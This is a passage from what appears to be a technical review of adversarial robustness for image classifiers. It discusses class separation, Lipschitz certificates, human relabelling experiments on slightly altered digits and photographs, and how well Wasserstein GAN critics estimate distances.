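Yang and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave every image a random label. On MNIST, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images fell from 0.737 to 0.231, so the real classes are much better separated than arbitrary groups of digits. On CIFAR-10 the minimum also fell, from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. With ten random labels, about nine in ten of an image's neighbours have a different label, so the 0.476 average is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any kind. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore about as far from its nearest neighbour as from the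 nearest picture of something else, and the separation between classes mostly reflects how far apart all the photographs are.

### From separation to a robust classifier

Separation matters because it is enough to prove that a robust classifier exists. Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative, and every positive image is more than c away from every negative one. Huster and colleagues define a score by

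- f(x) = 1 − (2/c)·d(x, x⁺) if x is within c/2 of x⁺, the nearest positive image;
- f(x) = −1 + (2/c)·d(x, x⁻) if x is within c/2 of x⁻, the nearest negative image;
- f(x) = 0 everywhere else.

The graph of f has a cone on each image, pointing up for positive images and down for negative ones. An upward and a downward cone can't overlap, because a point within c/2 of both images would put the two images less than c apart. Inside a cone, the distance to the nearest image changes by at most as much as x moves, so f changes at a rate of at most 2/c. The cones reach zero where the flat part begins, so f has no jumps and 2/c is a Lipschitz constant for the whole function. If we move a positive image by less than c/2, it stays within c/2 of the original, so its score is still above zero. The same holds for negative images with the signs reversed, so every image in the dataset has a certified radius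 of c/2.

For the 95% of MNIST images that are at least c = 4.06 from another class, the Lipschitz constant is 2/4.06 ≈ 0.49 and the radius is 2.03. For CIFAR-10, the constant is 0.44 and the radius is 2.29. Rescaling the score would change the constant but not the radius. Huster and colleagues extend the construction to ten classes with one such score for each class against the rest.

Yang and colleagues handle several classes directly by scoring each class as the distance from x to that class, divided by r, and choosing the class with the smallest score. At an image of a 4, the score for 4 is zero and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so 4 still has the smallest score. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can do this exactly in ℓ∞. The first layer has one unit for each training image, which computes the distance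 from that image to the input, and the second layer finds the smallest distance in each class. It is harder to determine how large an ordinary ReLU network has to be. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies this problem for radii that are a given fraction of half the class separation.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the measurements and the theorem that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They were responding to Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed data on which every accurate classifier must be fragile. One feature in that data usually equals the label, and each of the others is Gaussian noise whose mean shifts slightly with the label. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the two classes overlap. The proof also requires changes to the input at least as large as the distance between the two means. Neither condition holds for the measured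 datasets at the usual perturbation sizes, so Yang and colleagues are right that a trade-off is not inevitable on these benchmarks.

### What the existence proof leaves open

The construction does not use the content of the images. Half of 0.231 is about 0.116, which is more than the radius of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used on MNIST. The theorem therefore also provides a perfectly robust classifier for their randomly labelled digits. This agrees with an experiment by Béthune and colleagues in which a 1-Lipschitz network memorised random labels with large margins.

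The theorem also needs separation over every possible image of each class, which nobody has measured. The measurements cover only 70,000 images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test set. That is a fair reply if the aim is to do well on the test set, but it doesn't address all the images a person could label. Someone can draw a 4 and close its top a little more in each copy until it becomes a 9. If the steps are small enough, the same person will at some point give two nearly identical images different labels. Over this larger set of images, the class separation is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

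MNIST itself contains digits near such a border. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, notes that some test images of 3 and 5, 4 and 9, or 8 and 9 cannot be told apart from the image alone. Yet no test image is closer than 0.812 in ℓ∞ to a training image of another class. Two digits can be equally readable as a 4 or a 9 and still differ by almost the full range at some pixel, because no two people put the edge of a stroke in exactly the same place. A large pixel separation is therefore compatible with classes that overlap in meaning. (Whether the right answer can change within a certified radius is a matter for experiments with human labellers.)

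Learning such a classifier is a separate problem. Huster and colleagues expect their function to do badly on new images. It gives a score of zero to any new digit more than 2.03 from every training image, so it can't classify that digit. Shifting the thin stroke by one pixel moves an image three times that far.

Yang and colleagues tested whether standard networks can represent a robust solution by training them on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attacks of size 0.031. When the test images were held out of training, the most robust of their basic training methods reached 84.5% accuracy on them and 48.6% under attack, about 43 points below its accuracy under attack on the training images. The attack had only ten steps, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the same method lost less than one point between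 training and test images.

Learning a robust classifier may require more data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. So the existence proof may be correct but of little use when only 50,000 training images are available.

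### Nearest neighbours as a test of distance

The network of Zhang and colleagues is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. Such a classifier learns no features, so its error rate depends on the distance and the stored examples. The error rate is therefore a fairly direct test of how well a distance reflects which digit an image shows.

*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, collects many results of this kind. Its error rates for plain ℓ2 distance range from 3.09% to 5.0%. Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer (2022) reproduced the 3.09% figure using a single neighbour in *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier*. The table adds their own result and two figures from Keysers, one for shape matching with the full training set and one for people.

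| How the classifier compares images | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 3.09% |
| ℓ2, with copies of the training images shifted by one pixel | 2.3% |
| ℓ2, after straightening slant, removing noise and blurring | 1.80% |
| Tangent distance | 1.1% |
| Shape matching | 0.54% |
| Pixels free to match nearby pixels | 0.52% |
| ℓ2 in small windows, with shifted, rotated and stretched training images | 0.48% |
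| People (estimate) | 0.2% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier using plain ℓ2 distance gets about 97% of the digits right, a good deal better than the stroke example suggests. With 60,000 stored digits, there is often one in nearly the same position and style, so the classifier seldom has to rely on large distances. It also helps that MNIST digits come already scaled and centred. LeCun and Cortes mention that nearest-neighbour methods improve further if the digits are centred by their bounding box instead of their centre of mass.

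Blurring probably helps because a blurred stroke, like a thicker one, still overlaps its shifted copy. The larger gains come from distances that permit small deformations. Simard, Le Cun and Denker introduced the oldest of these in the table, tangent distance, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*. They illustrate the need for it with a 9 that is closer in ℓ2 to a particular 4 than to another 9, although the two 9s differ mainly in rotation and thickness.

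The slightly rotated versions of an image form a curve in pixel space. If we also allow shifts, scaling, shearing, squeezing and changes of line thickness, they form a curved seven-dimensional surface. The distance between two such surfaces would ignore these changes, but it is hard to compute, so Simard and colleagues replace each surface with the flat plane that touches it at the original image. Finding the closest points of two planes is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the distance between those points is called the tangent distance. When they shifted a 16 × 16 image of a digit sideways, the ℓ2 distance from the original grew immediately, while the tangent distance stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels.

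On digits from US mail envelopes, this lowered the nearest-neighbour error from 5.9% to 2.6%. Two members of the group who labelled the same test images by hand had an error rate of 2.5%. Leaving out line thickness raised the method's error to 3.3%.

The two matching methods allow each part of a digit to move separately. Shape matching, as Keysers describes it, picks points along the outline of each digit and records how the other outline points lie around each one. It pairs up points with similar surroundings, bends one digit to fit the other, and repeats. The pixel-matching method matches each pixel of the test image to the best counterpart within a small area of the stored image, comparing the brightness gradients in a 3 × 3 patch around each. Keysers set the parameters of a simple version of this method on a different dataset and ran it once on MNIST, where its error rate was 0.54%. This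 figure is more trustworthy than many others on this benchmark, because researchers often tried several settings on the test images and published the best result.

Setterqvist and colleagues kept ℓ2 but applied it in windows of 11 × 11 pixels, searching separately for the best match in each window. The top of a new 4 can then match one stored 4 while its stem matches another. They also enlarged the training set to 4.86 million images by shifting, rotating and stretching the originals.

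Allowing for deformations thus removes more than four fifths of the errors that plain ℓ2 makes. But the nearest-neighbour test only checks whether the closest image is of the right class. Using a single Lipschitz constant also requires that a distance of 5 represent the same amount of change for a 1 as for an 8.

Tangent distance is excellent for finding neighbours but useless here as a basis for L. Simard and colleagues point out that ignoring rotation completely would be a mistake, since it would turn a 6 into a 9. Their distance avoids this when it compares a 6 and a 9 directly. But suppose a network's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to tangent distance, and we turn a 6 upside down in n equal steps. If the pixel values change smoothly, the tangent plane follows the rotation so closely that the tangent distance covered in each step shrinks like 1/n², and the total over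 n steps is roughly 1/n. With enough steps the total is as small as we like, so the scores must be the same for the 6 and the upside-down 6.

### Small rotations and shifts

If a distance counts a harmless change as large, a guarantee in that distance offers little protection against the change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on such changes. They rotated MNIST digits by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction, trying 31 angles and 25 positions for each digit. An image counted as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

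| MNIST network | Unchanged digits | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| Trained on randomly rotated and shifted digits | 99.53% | 98.66% | 98.23% | 95.79% |

Training against pixel attacks gave no protection here, and the resulting network did far worse than the ordinary one on shifts. On CIFAR-10, the worst combination of shift and rotation reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.8% and the ℓ∞-trained network's to 6.0%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. They did not have people label the transformed digits, and a 30° turn is not small, but a person would presumably still read most of them correctly.

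The failure is unsurprising given the pixel distances involved. Moving a fully white stroke by one pixel has an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and every possible image lies within 1 of every other. A certificate large enough to cover the shift would therefore cover all images, which is possible only if the classifier always gives the same answer. In ℓ2, the shifted thin stroke is 6.32 from the original, while the blank image is only 4.47 away, so a certificate covering the shift would require the network to classify a blank image as a 1. Better training can't fix this because the problem comes from how distance is measured.

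The last row of the table shows that a network can still handle shifts well without such a certificate. Training on transformed digits solved most of the problem on MNIST. It was less effective on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the worst combination rose to 58.9%, and it hardly helped on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.9%.

Much larger models still have this problem. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that the predictions of DINOv2 and Open-CLIP, two widely used image models, changed after shifts too small for people to notice. It also examined a method that gives perfectly consistent predictions when a shifted image wraps around, so that whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. That method was not robust to realistic shifts, where the camera moves and new content enters the frame.

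## Experiments in which people relabel slightly changed images

Pixel distance counts a harmless one-pixel shift as a large change. For a certificate, it is worse when pixel distance counts a meaningful change as small. If a small change in pixel distance turns a 4 into a 9, a network with a certificate covering that change must still answer 4, which is now wrong. An image changed slightly so that the right answer changes but the model's answer does not is called an invariance example. In an adversarial example, the slight change alters the model's answer but not the right answer.

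To find out how common these images are, researchers have to make them and ask people what they see, because a dataset contains hardly any of them.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, slightly changed 100 random MNIST test images to turn them into other digits. For the ℓ0 version, a program compared each image with training images of other digits, including slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized versions, and picked the closest. If the image is an 8 and the closest match is a 3, the pixels where the two differ strongly form a few clusters, and perhaps only one cluster matters for turning the 8 into a 3. The program tried every combination of clusters and used a generative network, which models what digits look like, to pick the most convincing result.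 This halved the number of changed pixels. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

In the simpler ℓ∞ version, the program chose a digit of another class and moved every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. The researchers made the images without using any of the classifiers under test, so they could test all of them on the same images.

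Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. The evaluators were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
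| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is probably slightly too high. The paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 rather than 100. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives 48, 34 and 18 under the 70% rule, and 14 instead of 21 for ℓ∞ 0.3. The larger figures may count every image whose most common label was new, however narrow the majority.

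At the same limit, the figure rises from 37% to 88% when a person makes the changes instead of the program, because a person knows which strokes matter, while the program blends two digits. The automated figures are therefore closer to a lower bound. The limit of 0.4 also matters because it is close to 0.5, at which one could turn every purely black-and-white image into the same uniform grey. Within a limit of 0.4, one can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, so the two look almost equally strong. With a limit of 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.3, and the old stroke still dominates.

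People relabelled about a fifth of the MNIST digits that were changed within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, although the separation between classes had suggested that this radius was safe. Class separation also overstates the safe distance in ℓ0. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched for the closest MNIST digits of different classes, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair in ℓ0 was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels, more than twice as many as the program needed to change.

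### A network with a proof

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network from *Towards stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks* (2019). The network provably gives the correct test label for at least 87% of the MNIST test images and keeps that label for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that distance, it gave the original test label 96% of the time. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of them (the figure is 60% in Tramèr and colleagues' introduction) and on only 12% of the hand-made images, where guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

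These figures follow almost directly from the human labels. People relabelled 37 of the 100 automated images, so a classifier that always kept its original, correct answer would agree with them on the other 63. On the hand-made images, where 88% of the labels changed, it would agree on 12%. The result is therefore weak evidence about this particular network, because its proof was valid and any other network with a valid proof for the same images would fail in the same way.

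If 88% of all test digits have some image within 0.4 that people read as a different digit, a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer near each of those digits. Its certified robust accuracy at 0.4 could therefore not exceed 12%. A network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% would provably give the wrong answer to some image near at least 75% of the test digits (87 + 88 − 100). The 88% comes from only 50 hand-made images and could be off by about ten points, but a certified robust accuracy far above 12% at this radius would still be a sign of error.

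The proof bounded the scores over the box of images around each test digit, without using a Lipschitz constant. But the argument depends only on which images the guarantee covers. If a Lipschitz bound and a margin certify a radius of 0.4 in ℓ∞, they guarantee the same answer on the same images, and that answer is wrong on the same ones. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore include training for a small Lipschitz constant among the methods that worry them.

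Brau and colleagues explain that a verifier checks a radius the user has chosen, whereas a Lipschitz certificate returns a radius for each image. A 4 that is nearly a 9 could therefore, in principle, receive a smaller radius than a clear 4. However, ordinary training labels contain no information about where people would change their minds, so there is no reason to expect the radii to follow human judgement closely.

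The evidence is less direct for ℓ2, the distance that most Lipschitz networks use. Changing 26 pixels by 0.5 to 1 each gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5 to 5, well beyond the radius of 1.58 used in MNIST certification. Neither study had people label digits altered within that radius. Changing 27 pixels by 0.3 each would stay within it, and might be enough to close the top of a 4 faintly. Goodfellow also lists a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2, so balls of radius 1.58 around them almost touch. Some labels probably do change within 1.58, but these experiments don't show how many.

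### Ordinary and robust networks compared

Tramèr and colleagues counted how often various networks gave the new label to the images that people had relabelled. Two of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images that an attack has altered within a set limit. Another network, Binary-ABS, rounds every pixel to black or white and then picks the digit whose generative model best fits the result.

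| Agreement with the new human label | ℓ0 images | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS fails because it rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. A new stroke drawn at 0.4 becomes black and disappears, although people can see it in the original. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become the same image after rounding. Rounding makes the network very stable in ℓ∞ and barely reduces its accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly near black or white already.

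The comparison with the ordinary network is weaker than it appears in the table. The 0.3 column is based on only 21 images, so 33% is seven images. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network's labels matched people's on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, about the same as several robust networks. The result seems to depend on which ordinary network is used.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture against ℓ∞ changes of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the changes in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled digits. Networks trained against ℓ1 changes showed the same pattern on the ℓ0 images.

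Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial problem to explain how such networks can still do well on the test set. One feature is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the right answer. A second feature is +1 or −1, and its sign has little to do with the answer in general but nearly always matches it in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on that data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first feature reverses the right answer. If we select classifiers by how large a change they withstand, we will therefore prefer the one that uses the wrong feature. Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is unaffected by changes of 0.4, although the amount of ink doesn't define an 8.

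### A distance that agrees with the labels

Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with human labels if, for any image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. Pixel distances don't meet this definition, because closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 can be a smaller ℓ2 change than moving a thin stroke by one pixel.

They then prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Suppose we had such a distance. We could store one example of each digit and measure how far a new image is from each of them. If the new image is a 4, only the stored 4 shares its label, so by the definition of an aligned distance it is the closest. The same holds for every other digit, so nearest-neighbour classification with ten stored images would never make a mistake.

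Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can write down an aligned distance: 0 between identical images, 1 between different images with the same label and 2 between images with different labels. (The paper uses 0 for all images with the same label, which is not strictly a distance.)

If a distance isn't aligned, no choice of radius gives complete protection. Let r be the distance from an image of a 4 to the nearest image that people label differently, say a 9. Misalignment at this image means that some other picture of a 4, perhaps a shifted copy, is at least as far away as the 9, so any radius that covers the shifted copy also covers the 9. With a radius smaller than r, the network may get the shifted copy wrong, which is excessive sensitivity. The network must get the 9 wrong if the radius is larger than r, which is excessive invariance.

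A large radius makes a mistake on the 9 unavoidable, whereas a small radius only leaves the shifted 4 without a guarantee. The network may still classify the 4 correctly, as networks trained on shifted digits usually do. The smaller radius is therefore the safer choice when in doubt.

The lemma concerns alignment, which is a very strong requirement because every 4 in any handwriting must be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. A certificate is truthful as long as the label stays the same within the radius it states, and the lemma does not show that this weaker condition is hard to meet.

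Both the definition and the 70% rule assume that an image has one right label or none. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested digits for which this is doubtful. They generated images near the boundaries between classes, using a diffusion model to keep them looking like handwriting, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 of them. People disagreed on more than half of these images. The differences were partly personal, since a network adapted to one individual's answers predicted that person's choices about five percentage points better than a network adapted to the whole group's. The measurement is rough because each image received only about six answers, but an image near a boundary may have no single right label for a certificate to preserve.

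### Do smaller radii solve the problem?

False certificates can be avoided by certifying only small radii, within which no label changes. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ radius would have to be below 0.3. Jacobsen and colleagues add that a single radius may not suit all digits, since some pairs are easier to turn into each other than others.

But Tramèr and colleagues found that even conservative radii did harm. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits than an undefended network did. Training against changes of 0.2 made networks worse on images altered by 0.3 or more, so the excessive invariance extended beyond the training radius. Robustness fell sharply beyond that radius. A network trained at 0.3 withstood attacks of that size on 92% of test images, but attacks of size 0.4 on only 7%.

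An example from Jacobsen and colleagues shows how this can happen with a small Lipschitz constant. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which. Their classifier computes the length of the first 490 coordinates and compares it with a threshold. This score is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, and the classifier is right on nearly all test points because the last ten coordinates usually add little to the length. Enlarging only those ten can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the score. For a typical point, this takes a step of about 0.7, while its certified radius is about 0.15. The certificate is correct, but the classifier ignores a change that alters the right answer. L limits how much the score can change but sets no minimum, so a small L can't ensure that a network responds to any particular change.

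The MNIST evidence on small radii comes from adversarial training. Lipschitz networks could plausibly have the same side effect, but these experiments did not test for it.

Data augmentation helps to some extent. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they first rotated and shifted slightly and then altered within an ℓ∞ limit. Augmentation brings training images of different classes closer together in pixel distance, so a network cannot keep its answer constant over a large radius around every image without misclassifying some of them. As expected, robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, and the networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. Networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

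### Colour photographs

Networks can be stable over unusually large distances on MNIST. Researchers use much smaller distance limits for photographs, so one might hope that labels never change within those limits.

For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) divided 399 people into groups that saw either original images, adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, or images altered by a similar amount to mislead both people and a network. One of the team made the misleading MNIST images by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm started from a distorted image and kept its pixel distance from the original fixed. The distorted image had low structural similarity to the original, a measure based on local patterns of light and contrast.

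| Share of correct human answers | Original | Adversarial example | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, images at about the same pixel distance affected people very differently. On MNIST, people were confident in their wrong answers, so they evidently saw another digit. On CIFAR-10 their confidence dropped sharply, which suggests that many photographs had become hard to recognise without looking like anything else. The distance limits were also large. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is over forty times the 0.14 radius in the *LiST* experiments. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

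Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the usual limit of 8/255. They trained networks of many sizes on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off near 90% accuracy under attack, even for unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. Their best network reached 73.7%. They asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images on which an attack had succeeded.

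Of these images, 727 were judged invalid, meaning that too few of the four labellers could recognise the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of a different class. Assuming people would be right on every image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

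The close match is partly luck. All three people belonged to the research team, and their accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 photographs was also below 90%. Perhaps a third of the ten-point shortfall therefore comes from pictures that were hard to recognise before the attack. The attack also targeted the network, so a search for images that mislead people would probably find more. Still, 727 of 10,000 images were invalid at less than a third of the ℓ∞ radius that the class separation of CIFAR-10 would allow. The finding is less worrying for Lipschitz networks, because changing every colour value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the 0.14 mentioned above.

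*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives anecdotal support for the same conclusion. A lecture audience saw a photograph of a house and one of a sea, each altered by at most 8/255, and mostly chose the labels the attack was targeting, "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea. The anecdote is weak evidence on its own because the audience had only a few classes to choose from and Fort was defending his own method.

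Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide much stronger evidence for larger photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered ImageNet pictures within an ℓ2 distance of 30, which averages about 20 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value, and showed each one for a fifth of a second. When they used an ordinary network to choose the changes, people hardly noticed a difference in category. When they used an adversarially trained network, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. They could also get people to choose a particular target category out of nine 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

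People also tolerate random noise of this size. Human judgement, like a network's scores, is therefore stable when an image changes in most directions and sensitive in a few, but ordinary adversarial attacks rarely find the few that affect people. A limit on the size of changes can look safe when tested with noise or ordinary adversarial examples, even if some images within the limit show something else.

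Robust networks are useful for finding slightly changed images that people relabel, because they are sensitive to some of the same changes as people, but they still categorize images differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images matched individual participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

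The average of 50% follows from the design, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, a person agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could have found a single network that people agreed with much more often than the others, but it did not. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's labels matched 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust on the standard benchmark did not match people's labels more often.

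Reznik and colleagues did not keep their images within a fixed pixel distance of any photograph, so they tested where the networks' category boundaries lie, not whether a particular radius is safe. All the networks had been trained to be stable within 4/255, and that training does not directly address images further away.

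## Comparing two sets of images through pixel distance

The labelling experiments tested pixel distance one image at a time. Researchers also use it to compare whole collections, such as a set of computer-generated digits and a set of real ones. The standard method involves 1-Lipschitz functions.

### Matching one set to another

Suppose there are n real images and n generated ones. We pair each real image with a different generated one, measure the distance within each pair and average the distances. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) is the smallest average over all such pairings. The distance within a pair is called the ground distance, and for images it is usually ℓ2 pixel distance. If the sets differ in size, an image's weight can be split among several images in the other set. The same idea extends to continuous distributions.

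Suppose two real images each show a white stroke twenty pixels tall and one pixel wide, at column 10 in one image and column 14 in the other. One generator produces the same strokes one pixel to the right, at columns 11 and 15. Moving the stroke sideways by any number of pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.32, so the average distance between generated and real images is 6.32 whichever way they are paired. Another generator produces two copies of the average of the real images, which shows both strokes at half brightness. Each copy differs from either real image by 0.5 at forty pixels, which gives a distance of √10 ≈ 3.16.

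The blurred set is therefore half as far from the real images as the shifted set. Most people would say that the generator of shifted strokes had nearly succeeded and that the other had produced images unlike either original. Even two blank images, at 4.47, are closer to the real images than the shifted strokes are. W1 has its minimum in the right place, since a generator that reproduced the real images exactly would score 0, but it ranks imperfect generators poorly.

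### The same number from a 1-Lipschitz function

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives a second way to compute W1:

W1 = the largest value of (average of f over the real images − average of f over the generated images), over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

Half of this theorem is easy to prove. For any pairing and any 1-Lipschitz f, f(x) − f(y) is at most d(x, y) within each pair. Averaging over the pairs shows that the gap in average output is at most the average distance between paired images, so it can't exceed the smallest average distance over all pairings. The harder half is that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this limit. For the strokes, one such function is the distance from an image to the nearest generated image. It is zero on the generated images, and on both real images it equals 6.32 for the shifted set and 3.16 for the blurred one.

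The proof uses the same d for the function and for the pairs, so "1-Lipschitz" must be defined with respect to the ground distance. If the ground distance were ℓ∞, the W1 between the original and shifted sets would be 1, because a stroke and its shifted copy differ by at most 1 at any pixel. A function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 can have a gap of 6.32 between these sets, which would greatly overestimate that W1.

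Rescaling a function changes its Lipschitz constant and the gap between its averages on the two image sets by the same factor. The largest possible gap is therefore L times W1 when the constant can be as high as L instead of 1. If a network's L is unknown, its estimate of W1 is uncertain by that factor.

### Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real images. Training then moves the generator's weights in the direction that makes the discriminator's task harder.

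Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed a GAN based on W1 in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). Its discriminator, called the critic, is a Lipschitz-constrained network that outputs a single number. The critic is trained to widen the gap between its average outputs on real and generated images, and the generator is trained to narrow it. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues explain the motivation in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021). The original GAN implicitly minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays at its maximum as long as the two distributions do not overlap. A generator far from the data therefore gets almost no indication of which way to move, whereas W1 falls smoothly as the distributions approach each other.

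When pixel distance is the ground distance, this smoothness applies to brightness but not always to position, since a thin stroke moved sideways is the same distance from the original however far it moves. Fading out the misplaced stroke while fading in the correct one steadily reduces the distance, and the halfway image is the grey average of the two.

The original method keeps the critic's L finite by clipping every weight to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, but the value of L remains unknown. Gulrajani and colleagues soon replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which pushes the critic's slope towards 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated images but does not guarantee a bound on L. *Wasserstein GAN* reported that the critic's estimate of W1, correct only up to a constant factor, tracked the visual quality of the images. The corresponding estimate for an ordinary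 GAN stayed flat or rose while the images improved. A natural conclusion was that minimising W1 made the images good.

### How well critics estimate the distance

Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019, *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*) checked the estimates against exact values, which software can compute for small sets. They also tested an alternative, the c-transform, which leaves the critic f unconstrained. For each generated image y, it computes d(x, y) − f(x) for every real image x in the batch and keeps the smallest result. This is the largest value y can take without breaking the bound for any pair, so the constraint holds automatically within the batch.

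One test used pairs of fixed sets of 512 images, with each critic trained for 500 steps. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact W1 | 12.65 | 24.78 | 43.07 |
| c-transform | 12.64 | 24.77 | 43.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.21 | 11.10 | 28.17 |
| Weight clipping | 2.03 | 4.00 | 20.93 |

GAN training normally uses smaller batches. With batches of 64, the MNIST estimate fell to 1.49 for the gradient penalty and to 11.4 for the c-transform. Part of the shortfall comes from slow convergence, since on CIFAR-10 the gradient penalty's estimate had not fully settled after 15,000 steps.

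Stanczuk and colleagues trained a critic for far longer, using gradient penalty for 300,000 steps on batches of 64. They compared two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with an exact W1 of 41.21. To correct for the critic's Lipschitz constant L differing from 1, they divided its estimate by the steepest slope they found. The result was about a tenth of the true value. The steepest slope found is at most L, so dividing by L itself could not have raised the estimate. Changing the penalty strength, batch size, learning rate or architecture did not solve the problem.

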